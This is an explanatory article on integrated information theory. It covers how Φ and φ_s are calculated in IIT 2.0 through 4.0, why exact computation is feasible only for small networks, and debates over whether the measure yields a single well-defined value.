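# Can integrated information be computed, and does it have a single value?

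## What integrated information is and how it is calculated

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. Its central claim is that a conscious experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects inside a physical system. Under the theory, the quantity of consciousness is a number, Φ (read "big phi"), which is calculated from how the parts of the system act on one another. In principle, the same calculation applies to any physical system, including a brain, a photodiode or a computer chip.

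Tononi and his colleagues start from a handful of features of experience that they take to be self-evident, and infer from each one a property that a conscious physical system must have (*Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The calculation depends mainly on two of these features. Every experience is specific, in that having it rules out a vast range of others, and every experience is a single whole. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) illustrates the difference with a digital camera. A sensor made of a million on-off photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so a picture on it amounts to a million bits of information. But the photodiodes do not interact, so the camera would perform exactly as before if the chip were cut into a million pieces. Integrated information is meant to count only the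 information that belongs to a system as a whole, and none of the sensor's information does.

### The quantities involved

Entropy measures uncertainty about which state a system is in. If the possible states have probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and *n* on-off units have *n* bits when all their joint states are equally likely. When only one state is possible, the entropy is zero. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing lowers the entropy of another. Two fair coins have 1 bit of mutual information if they are glued together and none if they are separate.

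The causal facts about a system go into a transition probability matrix, a table with one row for each state the system could be in now. Each row lists the probability of every possible next state. Ideally, an experimenter fills in the table by setting the system to each state in turn, including states it would never reach if left alone, and recording what follows.

A partition cuts the system into parts by severing the connections between them. Most systems can be cut in many ways, and the value of integrated information depends on which cut the calculation uses. IIT uses the minimum information partition, the cut that makes the least difference, because other cuts can make a system seem more integrated than it is. If two dense clusters of units are joined by one thin wire, for example, cutting through the middle of a cluster would make a large difference, even though cutting the wire shows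 that the whole is nearly two separate systems.

With these pieces one can write down the simplest formula for integrated information, which subtracts the parts from the whole. Epasto and Nardelli (2010), in *On a model for integrated information*, set it out as

φ = ei(whole) − [ei(part 1) + ei(part 2) + …]

with the parts taken at the minimum information partition. Here *ei* stands for effective information, the drop in uncertainty about a system's previous state that comes from learning its present state. Following Balduzzi and Tononi, all previous states start out equally likely. For *n* binary units *ei* is then *n* bits minus whatever uncertainty about the past remains. Lopsided cuts tend to give low values for no interesting reason, so the formula divides by the entropy of the part with the least entropy when it compares two-way cuts, and then goes back to the undivided value once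 it has found the minimum.

### Two pairs of units

Take two binary units, A and B, that copy each other. At each step A takes on the state B had, and B takes on the state A had. Writing A's state first, the transition probability matrix is:

| Present state | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

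Suppose the pair is now in state 10. If we didn't know the present state, the four possible previous states would be equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Only 01 leads to 10, so the present state of the whole pair gives 2 bits of information about its past.

The next step is to cut the pair, and two units can be divided in only one way. Unit A is on because B was on, so A's own state one step earlier can't be inferred from its current state. The uncertainty about A's past remains 1 bit, so A by itself carries 0 bits. The same is true of B. Integrated information is therefore 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 bits, and it is the same for the other three states.

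If each unit instead copies itself, state 10 can only have come from 10, so the whole again carries 2 bits about its past. But A's state alone determines A's past, and B's determines B's, so each carries 1 bit. The result is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. This pair is a two-unit version of the camera sensor. Epasto and Nardelli proved more generally that, with equally weighted starting states, the formula gives zero for any set of units that splits into two halves with no influence on each other.

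The two copying pairs are unusual in having the same value in every state. In general, integrated information is defined for a system in a particular state. Balduzzi and Tononi give the example of three AND gates, each of which turns on only if the other two were on. State 001 has one possible predecessor and yields 3 bits of effective information, while 000 has four and yields 1 bit. A single figure for the system requires averaging across states. The sleep study *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* weights each state by how often it occurred.

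Another option is to build the average into the formula by replacing effective information with the mutual information between one moment and the next. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) uses this version, which also gives 2 bits and 0 bits for the two pairs when states are equally weighted. Awkwardly, the score can be positive even when information passes in only one direction. If a coin flip sets A at every step and B copies A's previous state, the whole carries 1 bit from one moment to the next and neither part carries any on its own, so the score is 1 bit.

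### The calculation in IIT 4.0

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) presents the current official version of the theory. It keeps the comparison of a whole with its parts but changes most of the method around it. The calculation first finds which units form a conscious system, then measures how much consciousness that system has.

The calculation starts with a candidate system, which is any set of units in its present state. It treats units outside the set as background conditions. It holds them at their current states when computing effects, and averages over their possible previous states, given the present, when computing causes. This gives a transition probability matrix for the candidate alone.

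The next step is to select one effect state and one cause state. For each possible next state, let *p* be its probability given the present state, and *q* its average probability over all present states, equally weighted. The score is *p* log₂(*p*/*q*), in units that Albantakis and colleagues call ibits, and the next state with the highest score is the system's effect state. A similar formula selects the cause state. The logarithm increases as *p* rises further above chance, and the factor *p* lowers the score when the system's influence is spread over many outcomes. For the mutual copiers in state 10, the next state 01 has *p* = 1 and *q* = 1/4, which gives 2 ibits.

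The next step is to cut the system into parts. Cuts in IIT 4.0 have a direction, so a cut can replace a part's inputs, its outputs, or both with noise. The integrated information across a cut is the smaller of two values, one for the cause side and one for the effect side. Both come from the same formula as before, with the probability after the cut in place of *q*. The minimum information partition is the cut with the lowest integrated information after dividing by the number of connections it severs. The system integrated information, φ_s ("small phi"), is the value for that partition before the division.

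The coin-flipper and its copier have a φ_s of zero because one of the possible cuts severs only the link from B to A. That link does not exist, so the cut makes no difference. The mutual copiers have a φ_s of 2 ibits. Severing one of their two links loses 1 ibit and severing both loses 2. The loss per link is the same, and in such ties the definition takes the larger value.

Overlapping sets of units can each have a positive φ_s, but according to IIT only one of them can be conscious. A set with a higher φ_s than every set overlapping it is a complex, which IIT considers a substrate of consciousness. The overlapping sets are excluded, and the search repeats among the remaining units. Albantakis and colleagues work through a three-unit network in which one pair has φ_s = 0.17, the full trio 0.13, and one member of the pair taken alone 0.04. The pair is the complex, so according to IIT the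 trio has no experience of its own, even though it is also integrated.

The comparison also covers the grain of description, which sets what counts as a unit, how long a time step lasts, and which differences count as different states. For example, one could describe a brain in terms of regions, neurons or molecules, and in steps of seconds or microseconds. IIT 4.0 requires the grain at which φ_s is highest. A large unit built from smaller ones qualifies only if its own φ_s is higher than that of any system within it. Without this condition, one could create integration just by grouping smaller units together.

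McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023), in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, describe an apparatus whose integration depends on which units are chosen. Two photons travel through a pair of crossed optical cables whose outputs feed back into their inputs, and each photon's polarization stands for 0 or 1. If the units are the photons, each keeps its own polarization, so the apparatus is a pair of self-copiers with no integration. If the units are the two places where the cables begin, each place gets its state from the other, so the apparatus is a pair of mutual copiers. McQueen and colleagues point out that the two descriptions cannot both be right, because Φ is supposed to be an objective property, and they use the rule of the highest value to choose the places over the photons. They are comparing only two descriptions of a very simple device,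 whereas an ordinary lump of matter has an enormous number of candidate descriptions.

Once a complex is identified, the second stage unfolds its internal structure. Every subset of its units in its current state is a potential mechanism. A mechanism constrains the past and next states of other sets of units, called its purviews. The calculation measures how hard this influence is to break up into separate parts, and keeps the cause purview and the effect purview with the highest values. If both values are above zero and the cause and effect agree with those of the whole system, the mechanism and its cause and effect form a distinction. The distinction's value, φ_d, is the smaller of the two. Distinctions whose causes or effects overlap on the same units in the same states form a relation, whose value, φ_r, can never exceed the smallest φ_d among its distinctions. Φ is the sum of all the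 φ_d and φ_r.

Φ for the mutual copiers, A and B, can be calculated by hand. In state 10, A is on and B is off. A's cause is that B was on, and its effect is that B will be on. This cause and effect form one distinction worth 1 ibit. They overlap because both concern B being on, and this self-relation adds another 1 ibit. B contributes the same two amounts. A and B taken jointly add nothing beyond what each contributes alone. Φ is therefore 4 in IIT 4.0, as McQueen and colleagues report. They give 2 for the same pair in IIT 2.0.

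φ_s and Φ are easy to confuse, and they can come apart by a wide margin. φ_s measures how strongly a system holds together and decides whether it is a complex, while Φ measures how much structure the complex contains and is the quantity IIT identifies with the amount of consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues compare three small circuits, each of three binary units, that all do the same job of counting eight coins. Two of them have φ_s = 2 ibits exactly, yet one has Φ = 21.01 and the other Φ = 3.64. The third circuit has one-way connections from its first unit to the other two, so its φ_s is zero and it falls apart into three one-unit complexes. With six units the spread is far larger. A ring in which each unit noisily copies its neighbor is a complex with Φ = 7.65, whereas a more richly connected lattice reaches 11,452, nearly all of it from more than 1.5 million relations among only 27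 distinctions.

Researchers do these calculations with PyPhi, a free software package that Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *PyPhi*, introduced for networks of binary elements.

### Four separate problems

People who say that Φ "cannot be computed" may be referring to any of four difficulties, and solving one would not solve the others.

People who say integrated information cannot be computed sometimes mean that the calculation takes too long. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, called the methods then in practical use computationally unfeasible, and *Beyond mimicry* says the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the system. This is a serious practical limit, but by itself it casts no doubt on the number, because a calculation too long for any computer can still have exactly one answer.

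The value also depends on which formula is used. The whole-minus-parts formula and IIT 4.0 give different results for the coin-flipper and its copier, and there are many other candidates. Tegmark classified possible measures by how they split up a system, which probability distributions they compare and how they measure the difference. This gave hundreds of combinations, of which only a handful met some modest requirements. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) tested six measures on simulated networks of eight units and found no two that agreed consistently. Even unlimited computing power would not show which of the six, if any, gives the amount of consciousness.

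Even if everyone settled on IIT 4.0, it might still give more than one value of Φ for the same system in the same state. The definition repeatedly requires choosing the best option (the best effect state, the best purview, the best set of units), and two options can be equally good. The mutual copiers had such a tie between two cuts, which a rule resolved. Albantakis and colleagues provide rules for other ties too, but note that the effect state a mechanism selects is not always unique. A tie doesn't matter if every way of breaking it gives the same Φ. Otherwise, Φ is undetermined until someone adds a further rule, which would need a justification.

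Finally, the formula may not apply to real physical systems. Every example so far is a model with a fixed set of units, a finite number of states and discrete time steps, in which the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, argue that brains and other physical systems fail the last condition at many of the grains that IIT requires one to compare. They conclude that Φ is not well defined for such systems and that nobody has computed it for one. If they are right, the values in the sleep study apply only to a discrete model of a neural circuit, because the circuit itself has no well-defined Φ.

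## Why exact Φ can be computed only for small systems

Supporters and critics of IIT agree that nobody can calculate exact Φ for a brain or a computer chip. The definition requires several searches for the best or worst option, and most of these searches are nested, so the numbers of options to check multiply.

### Counting the searches

The calculation starts from the transition probability matrix. A system of *n* on-off units has 2^n states, so the matrix has 2^n × 2^n entries, or about a million for 10 units and a trillion for 20. Mayner and colleagues explain that PyPhi needs fewer entries because IIT assumes that units do not influence one another within a single time step. Each row then needs only one probability per unit, which reduces the matrix for 20 units to about 21 million entries. But the number of rows still doubles with every added unit. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302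 neurons, and even if each neuron were only on or off, its matrix would need about 10^91 rows.

Any non-empty subset of a system's n units could be the complex, which gives 2^n − 1 candidate systems. Within a candidate, any non-empty subset could be a mechanism, and any non-empty subset could be that mechanism's purview, once for causes and again for effects. Each unit is either outside the candidate or inside it, and a unit inside can be in or out of the mechanism and in or out of the purview. That makes five possibilities per unit and roughly 5^n combinations, or nearly 10 million for 10 units and 95 trillion for 20.

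The partitions add to the computation. A system of *n* units can be divided into two parts in 2^(n−1) − 1 ways, or twice as many, about 2^n, if it matters which part loses its influence on the other. The count also depends on what is divided. *Computing Integrated Information* (Krohn and Ostwald, 2016) reformulates IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory, so that a unit's past and present count as separate items. Ten units then have 524,287 two-part cuts instead of 511.

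If any number of parts is allowed, the number of ways to divide a system of *n* elements is the *n*th Bell number. Bell numbers start small (1, 2, 5, 15, 52) but eventually grow faster than any exponential.

| | 5 units | 10 units | 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, 2^n | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Two-part cuts, ignoring direction | 15 | 511 | 524,287 |
| All groupings (Bell number) | 52 | 115,975 | about 5 × 10^13 |
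| Steps for IIT 3.0, n × 53^n | about 2 × 10^9 | about 2 × 10^18 | about 6 × 10^35 |

The search in IIT 4.0 must include cuts into more than two parts, because the theory ranks cuts by their loss per severed connection. *System Integrated Information* (2022) notes that cutting a system into more parts severs more connections, but the loss may grow more slowly than the number of severed connections. The finer cut then has the lower loss per connection and is selected. The direction of each cut matters too. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) counts 150 directed cuts for four units and 1,061 for five, compared with Bell numbers of 15 and 52. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, describes the search as O(n!), meaning that it grows at most in proportion to the factorial of *n*.

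In another respect, IIT 4.0 needs less computation than IIT 3.0. Under IIT 3.0, the effect of cutting a system is the change in its entire structure of distinctions, so the program has to rebuild that structure for every cut of every candidate system. IIT 4.0 finds the complex from φ_s, which needs only one cause state and one effect state, and then unfolds the structure once. However, Φ in IIT 4.0 also includes relations, and any set of distinctions might form one. A system of 10 units can have up to 1,023 distinctions, which have about 10^308 subsets, far too many for any program to check one by one.

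### What the calculation costs

Mayner and colleagues estimate that PyPhi needs on the order of *n* × 53^n steps to compute Φ under IIT 3.0 for a system of *n* units. Each added unit therefore multiplies the number of steps by more than 53. At 10^18 steps per second, the computation would take about two seconds for 10 units and about 19 billion years for 20, longer than the age of the universe.

Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, did their own count of the nested searches and got a smaller figure, 13^n. A unit inside the candidate system can be on either side of the system cut, in or out of the mechanism, and outside the purview, in its first part or in its second. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 options, and being outside the candidate makes 13. Hanson and Walker couldn't tell why their figure differs from 53^n, but suggested that the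 larger one might cover all partitions or count smaller operations. The second explanation seems plausible, because their figure counts comparisons between probability distributions, and each comparison takes multiple steps. IIT 3.0 compares distributions by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by shifting probability between states. According to Mayner and colleagues, one such comparison over *n* units can take on the order of *n* × 8^n steps.

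Published timings grow at a rate closer to 13^n than to *n* × 53^n. Mayner and colleagues ran PyPhi on rings of noisy majority gates, units that tend to turn on when most of their inputs are on. On 32 processor cores, PyPhi took about 1 second to find the complex for three units, 16 seconds for five and 2.75 hours for seven. The time grew about 10,000-fold from three units to seven, compared with about 29,000-fold for 13^n and 18 million-fold for *n* × 53^n. The gap between the timings and 53^n is therefore about three orders of magnitude, not the 40 that Hanson and Walker report. From five units to seven, each added unit multiplied the time by about 25. If that rate continued, a ring of ten would take nearly five years.

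Mayner and colleagues nevertheless give a practical limit of about 10 to 12 units. Running times vary widely between networks, and the limit presumably describes networks with enough missing connections for PyPhi to skip much of the calculation. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (*Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, 2019) give the same limit and add that researchers had studied systems of 20 to 30 units by making special assumptions about them. No limit seems to have been published for IIT 4.0 software. The exact calculations in *The price of knowing how a network computes* cover only four and five units, and the largest example from Albantakis and colleagues described above has six.

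All these figures are for one state of one network. Finding the highest or average Φ across states can mean repeating the calculation up to 2^n times. Users of PyPhi, as Mayner and colleagues describe it, must also choose the right grain beforehand, so comparing grains requires further computation.

### Shortcuts and what they give up

PyPhi uses some shortcuts that Mayner and colleagues prove leave the answer unchanged. If any unit has no path of connections to another, some one-way cut severs nothing and Φ is zero, so PyPhi discards the candidate without searching. It also skips purviews it can identify as reducible from the wiring. On the effect side, it computes the earth mover's distance by adding up the distances for single units, which takes about *n* steps instead of *n* × 8^n.

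PyPhi's "cut one" option can change the answer. It tries only the cuts that sever a single unit's inputs or outputs from the rest of the system, which leaves 2*n* cuts instead of about 2^n. The minimum over these cuts can't be lower than the minimum over all cuts, so exact Φ lies between zero and the result. This upper bound can be poor, for example when one thin wire joins two dense clusters, because the option never tries the cut through the wire. The option also doesn't reduce the searches over mechanisms and purviews. By Hanson and Walker's way of counting, one candidate of 20 units would still need about 10^17 comparisons, down from about 4 × 10^21. In the seven-unit ring, the option reduced the computing time from 2.75 hours to 0.63.

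Cutting a system can make a reducible mechanism irreducible, so PyPhi normally rebuilds the whole structure after each cut. With the "no new concepts" option ("concepts" is IIT 3.0's name for distinctions), it rechecks only the mechanisms that were irreducible before the cut. Mayner and colleagues say that new concepts are rare in many types of systems, but the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on Φ. The option does not help with calculating φ_s in IIT 4.0, because that calculation does not involve rebuilding the structure.

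One can also skip the search over candidates by assuming that the complex is the whole network, or whatever remains after removing units that have no inputs, have no outputs or can never change state. Either assumption fails if a smaller set has a higher value. Nilsen and colleagues tested these shortcuts and both PyPhi options on random networks of three to six units. The results stayed close to exact Φ, but none of the shortcuts greatly reduced the computation. This is expected because each one shortens or removes one search and leaves the others exponential.

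Simpler measures can allow larger reductions in computation. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, use measures that are submodular. Let *f*(S) be the information lost by separating a set of units S from the rest. The measure is submodular if *f*(S) + *f*(T) ≥ *f*(S ∪ T) + *f*(S ∩ T) for any two sets S and T, which means that adding a unit to a small set raises *f* at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. For such a measure, Queyranne's algorithm always finds the best two-part cut after about N^3 evaluations, which for 100 units is about a million evaluations, compared with 6 × 10^29 possible cuts.

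The guarantee holds for mutual information between the two parts, which resembles the measure in IIT 1.0. Kitazono and colleagues also tried the algorithm on two measures that are not submodular, stochastic interaction and geometric integrated information. Stochastic interaction measures how much predictive power is lost when each part's next state is predicted from that part alone. Geometric integrated information removes only the influences that pass between parts from one moment to the next. In simulated networks and recordings from monkey brains, the algorithm found the minimum cut almost every time, though it isn't guaranteed to. In networks too large for an exhaustive search, the researchers could only check its results against another search method that might also miss the minimum.

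None of this applies directly to official Φ, because the three measures are observational, the search covers only two-part cuts, and there are no mechanisms or purviews to search. Each evaluation is also fast only because Kitazono and colleagues assume bell-curve (Gaussian) statistics, for which a formula exists. Without that assumption, a single evaluation means summing over all possible states, and the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system.

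Other researchers replace the minimum information partition with a cut that is easier to find. Toker and Sommer (2016), in *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, divide a network into modules, which are groups of units with many connections within the group and few outside it. They infer the connections from correlations in recorded activity and find the modules in roughly *n* log *n* time. They argue that this suits the brain better because brains are modular, whereas the minimum partition might split off only a single unit. But the cut between modules need not be the one that loses the least information, so the result is a different quantity, not an estimate of the minimum with a known error.

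Using the finest partition, in which every unit is its own part, takes the least computation. Arsiwalla and Verschure (2016), in *The Global Dynamical Complexity of the Human Brain Network*, note that 100 units can be divided into equal halves in about 10^29 ways but have only one finest partition. They used it to calculate a value for a model of the human cortex with 998 regions. They also note that it gives the largest value of any partition, whereas IIT uses the cut that makes the least difference. The finest partition can therefore give the wrong value, as it does for four units in two separate pairs, where the units in each pair copy each other. The four units together carry 4 bits about their past and no unit carries any alone, so the whole-minus-parts formula gives 4 bits at the finest partition. Cutting between the pairs gives 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, which is correct because the pairs never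 interact.

### Whether the problem is provably hard

A problem with a huge number of options can still be solved quickly. The number of routes between two cities grows exponentially with the size of the map, yet a navigation program finds the shortest one almost at once. Similarly, Queyranne's algorithm quickly finds the minimum two-part cut when cuts are measured by mutual information. For a few very regular networks, a theorem can replace the search. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, proved that the minimum partition of a noisy ring in a uniform state cuts exactly two links, however long the ring. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved a lower bound on Φ for another family of rings.

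Writers often say that calculating Φ is "NP-hard", which is a much stronger claim. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Proving this for Φ would require showing how to convert any instance of a known NP-hard problem into a network whose Φ gives the answer. Nobody appears to have published such a proof for any version of Φ. *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Berdinsky and Ushakov, 2026), for example, calls the problem NP-hard, but its table of the number of two-part cuts shows only that trying every cut would take too long.

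In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured that even approximating Φ is NP-hard, and left the question as a challenge to readers. He was using a simplified Φ, based on how much each half of a system affects the other. He wrote that calculating it exactly is presumably #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. He didn't find this interesting, because the difficulty would come from calculating entropy exactly and not from searching for the best cut.

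Aaronson also specified that the network is given as a compact circuit diagram, and whether the problem is NP-hard depends on this. Computer scientists measure difficulty relative to the length of the input. If the input is the full transition probability matrix, it has 2^n rows. The running time of PyPhi's exhaustive method for IIT 3.0 grows roughly as 53^n, which is about the 5.7th power of 2^n. Computer scientists count a method as fast if its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input length, so this one qualifies. With the matrix as input, the problem therefore can't be NP-hard unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, which few experts believe. This argument doesn't cover IIT 4.0, because the number of partitions eventually outgrows every fixed power of 2^n.

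## The view that each system has one exact Φ

Tononi, Albantakis and their colleagues think a physical system has a Φ in the same way it has a mass, even if no computer could ever calculate it. Albantakis and colleagues accept the computational limits and add a practical one, that nobody could put a realistic system into all its possible states to fill in its transition probability matrix. But these are limits on observers, and the system's causes and effects are the same whether or not anyone measures them. It is also possible to prove things about a quantity at sizes where nobody can calculate it, as Mayeux's lower bound for arbitrarily long rings shows.

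The argument for a single value starts from the premise that how much experience someone is having does not depend on which formula a researcher prefers. In *Mechanism Integrated Information*, Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2021) conclude that IIT needs a measure that follows from its own principles and is the only one that satisfies them. Earlier versions of the theory borrowed their measures from elsewhere. IIT 2.0 used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and Barbosa and colleagues concede that there was no principled reason to prefer it.

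### From experience to physical requirements

Albantakis and colleagues begin with the fact that experience exists, which they consider undeniable because doubting it is itself an experience. They then identify five properties that they think every conceivable experience must have. For example, when someone wakes up in a white-walled bedroom, the experience exists for that person (intrinsicality). It is this particular experience and no other (information). The left and right sides of the view belong to a single experience (integration). The experience includes the whole scene ahead but nothing beyond it, such as the wall behind the person's head (exclusion). It also has parts that are related to one another, such as a body lying on a bed (composition).

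A property is included only if an experience without it can't be conceived. Albantakis and colleagues leave out space, time, emotion and the sense of self, because people can imagine experiences that lack them and sometimes have such experiences in dreams, meditation or on drugs. Unity passes this test because anyone who tries to imagine an experience that isn't unified ends up imagining two experiences, each unified.

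Proponents call these properties axioms and pair each with a postulate, a requirement that a conscious physical system must meet. Each postulate then corresponds to a part of the calculation:

| Axiom | Physical requirement | Part of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The units affect things and are affected by them | Probabilities of states, compared with chance |
| Intrinsicality | The system has causes and effects within itself | Outside units are background; all the system's states have equal weight |
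| Information | The system picks out one cause state and one effect state | The states with the highest intrinsic information |
| Integration | The system does this as a whole | The loss at the minimum information partition, φ_s |
| Exclusion | One definite set of units does it, at one grain | The set whose φ_s exceeds that of every overlapping set |
| Composition | Subsets of units have their own causes and effects, which overlap | Distinctions and relations, whose values add up to Φ |

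To get from the axioms to the requirements, Albantakis and colleagues explicitly assume that a world exists independently of experience, and that to exist physically is to be able to affect something and be affected by something. Calculating Φ from the requirements takes two more principles. The principle of maximal existence is that "what exists is what exists the most". Under this principle, the researcher chooses the highest value among candidate effect states, purviews, sets of units or grains. The principle of minimal existence is that "nothing exists more than the least it exists", so a system's integration is measured at its weakest cut.

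### The measure of intrinsic information

The calculation still needs a way to score how much difference a system makes to a particular state. *A measure for intrinsic information* (Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues, 2020) motivates its measure with a thought experiment. A person sits in a sealed room, reads symbols off a screen and passes them on with a keyboard. In one version, the symbols arrive through a single noiseless wire, so the screen shows a dot or a dash. In another, they arrive through eight wires and the screen shows any of 256 characters, but seven of the wires carry only noise.

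A communications engineer would rate both rooms at 1 bit per transmission, because a suitable code could recover the signal from the one good wire. The person inside has no such code and cannot inspect the wires. In the room with eight wires, the character on the screen is right only once in 128 times, and the person can't tell when it is right. Barbosa and colleagues think a neuron is in the same position, because it cannot agree on a code with the neurons that send it signals.

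They therefore look for a measure D(P, Q), where P gives the probability of each symbol the sender may have chosen, given what is on the screen, and Q gives the probabilities by chance. They require it to have three properties:

- Causality: D is zero exactly when P and Q are the same.
- Specificity: D is the highest value of some function f(*p*, *q*) over individual states, not an average or sum over all of them.
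- Intrinsicality: adding an independent noiseless channel adds that channel's value to D (expansion), while adding a channel of pure noise with *m* equally likely states divides D by *m* (dilution).

Barbosa and colleagues prove that only one measure has all three properties, apart from a constant that sets the unit:

D(P, Q) = max over states of *p* log(*p*/*q*)

They call it the intrinsic difference. The logarithm comes from expansion. In a noiseless channel *p* is 1, and chance probabilities multiply when channels combine, so f has to turn products into sums, as a logarithm does. Dilution explains the factor *p*. Adding pure noise with *m* states divides both *p* and *q* by *m*, which leaves the logarithm of their ratio unchanged, so the factor *p* is needed to divide the result by *m*. Extending the formula from these special cases to every *p* and *q* also takes some assumption about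 how smoothly f varies.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses the same expression but adds it up over all states. The difference shows up when there is noise:

| Input wires | *p* | *q* | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Intrinsic difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 noiseless | 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 ibit |
| 8 noiseless | 1 | 1/256 | 8 bits | 8 ibits |
| 1 noiseless, 1 noisy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 bit | 0.5 ibits |
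| 1 noiseless, 7 noisy | 1/128 | 1/256 | 1 bit | 0.008 ibits |

In the last row, the good wire rules out half of the 256 characters, leaving 128 equally likely ones. Each contributes 1/128 × log₂ 2 = 1/128. The divergence is the sum of all 128 contributions, which is 1 bit, whereas the intrinsic difference is just one of them, 1/128.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence thus fails specificity because it sums over states, and fails intrinsicality because noise doesn't dilute it. Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable parameter, satisfies specificity in the limit where only the most informative state counts, but noise still doesn't dilute it. Some other measures fail expansion because they always score independent channels together lower than the sum of their separate scores, even without noise. According to Barbosa and colleagues, the earth mover's distance used in IIT 3.0 also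 lacks specificity and intrinsicality.

Because of dilution, the intrinsic difference peaks at a certain system size. If every wire is right 88% of the time, the intrinsic difference rises up to eight wires and then falls, while the divergence increases with every added wire.

### How IIT 4.0 uses the measure

Albantakis and colleagues call the logarithm informativeness and the factor *p* selectivity. They select a system's effect state using the intrinsic difference between the probabilities of the next state given the present one and the probabilities by chance. The tension between growth and dilution helps determine how large a conscious system can be. In one of their six-unit networks, a single unit carries all traffic between the others. Many different states therefore lead to the same state, selectivity drops, and the network breaks up into one complex of two units and four complexes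 of one unit each.

On the cause side, the score for a possible past state is

*p*(past state, given the present) × log₂[*p*(present, given that past state) / *p*(present by chance)]

Albantakis and colleagues note that this is not strictly the intrinsic difference between two distributions. With all past states weighted equally, Bayes' rule makes it numerically equal to that difference.

The calculation of φ_s departs further from the theorem. The intrinsic difference between the intact system and the cut one would be the highest score over all states, but the calculation in IIT 4.0 scores only the cause and effect states selected before the cut. Albantakis and colleagues defend the same order of steps for mechanisms, arguing that what a mechanism causes should not depend on how it might be divided. This reason is sensible, but with this order of steps, φ_s has the form of the intrinsic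 difference and is not covered by the proof of uniqueness.

### What the theorem leaves open

A uniqueness theorem depends on the properties it assumes. Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge that someone might find dividing by *m* "somewhat arbitrary". They answer that adding noise with *m* states divides the causal power over any one state by *m*, so the measure has to fall by the same factor. Noise does divide the probability of each state by *m*, but causal power falls by the same factor only if it is proportional to probability, which is the point in dispute. If noise were instead required to divide the measure by √*m*, the function √*p* log(*p*/*q*) would meet every requirement. This function agrees with the intrinsic difference for noiseless systems, but in the example with wires that are right 88% of the time, it peaks at 16 wires instead of eight. The choice could therefore affect which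 set of units has the highest φ_s, and so which system is conscious.

Specificity has also changed. In the 2021 paper, Barbosa and colleagues added an absolute value, so that a mechanism could have an effect by making a state less likely. In one example, a four-unit mechanism selects "all three units off" as its effect even though its present state makes that outcome less likely than chance. Albantakis and colleagues removed the absolute value because they hold that a cause should raise the probability of its effect. Both versions came with a uniqueness theorem, but the two theorems single out different measures.

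The theorem doesn't cover several later steps, including the choice of which partitions to allow. If unit A influences B and C, a cut that separates A only from C measures only A's influence on C. If such cuts were allowed, a single unit would always score as low as its weakest connection. Barbosa and colleagues rule them out by requiring every cut to either split the mechanism or separate it from its entire purview, because a single unit has no parts and everything it does is irreducible. They also allow cuts in which a part contains none of the mechanism's units. In their example, two units of a three-unit mechanism have opposite effects on the same unit of the purview, and the mechanism's integrated information is zero if these cuts are allowed and positive if they aren't.

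Another choice is to divide by the number of connections a cut severs. Albantakis and colleagues justify this by noting that this number is the highest loss the cut could cause in any system, so dividing by it compares large and small cuts fairly. Without this division, the search would tend to split off single units. But under a literal reading of the principle of minimal existence, the cut chosen should be the one with the smallest loss, not the smallest loss per connection. For the mutual copiers, the smallest loss is 1 ibit, from severing one link, whereas the official φ_s is 2.

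φ_s and φ_d also take the lower of the cause value and the effect value. This guarantees zero for anything that lacks causes or lacks effects, as the existence postulate requires. So would the geometric mean, the square root of the two values multiplied together. One mechanism in the 2021 paper has a cause value of 0.09 and an effect value of 0.04. The official rule gives 0.04 and the geometric mean 0.06. The principle of minimal existence favors the lower value, so the result depends on accepting that principle as well as the axiom.

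The last step is to add up the values of the distinctions and relations. To give relations a value, Albantakis and colleagues assume that a distinction's φ_d is spread evenly over the units in its cause and effect. They then add the relations to the distinctions at full weight. If they counted only distinctions, the mutual copiers would have a Φ of 2 instead of 4, and the six-unit lattice would lose nearly all of its 11,452. Barbosa and colleagues had already written that expansion and dilution would need adapting for Φ, because each added unit doubles the number of potential distinctions. It is also unclear whether IIT needs a single total, since Barrett and colleagues argue that one can accept the theory and still describe a state of consciousness by several quantities.

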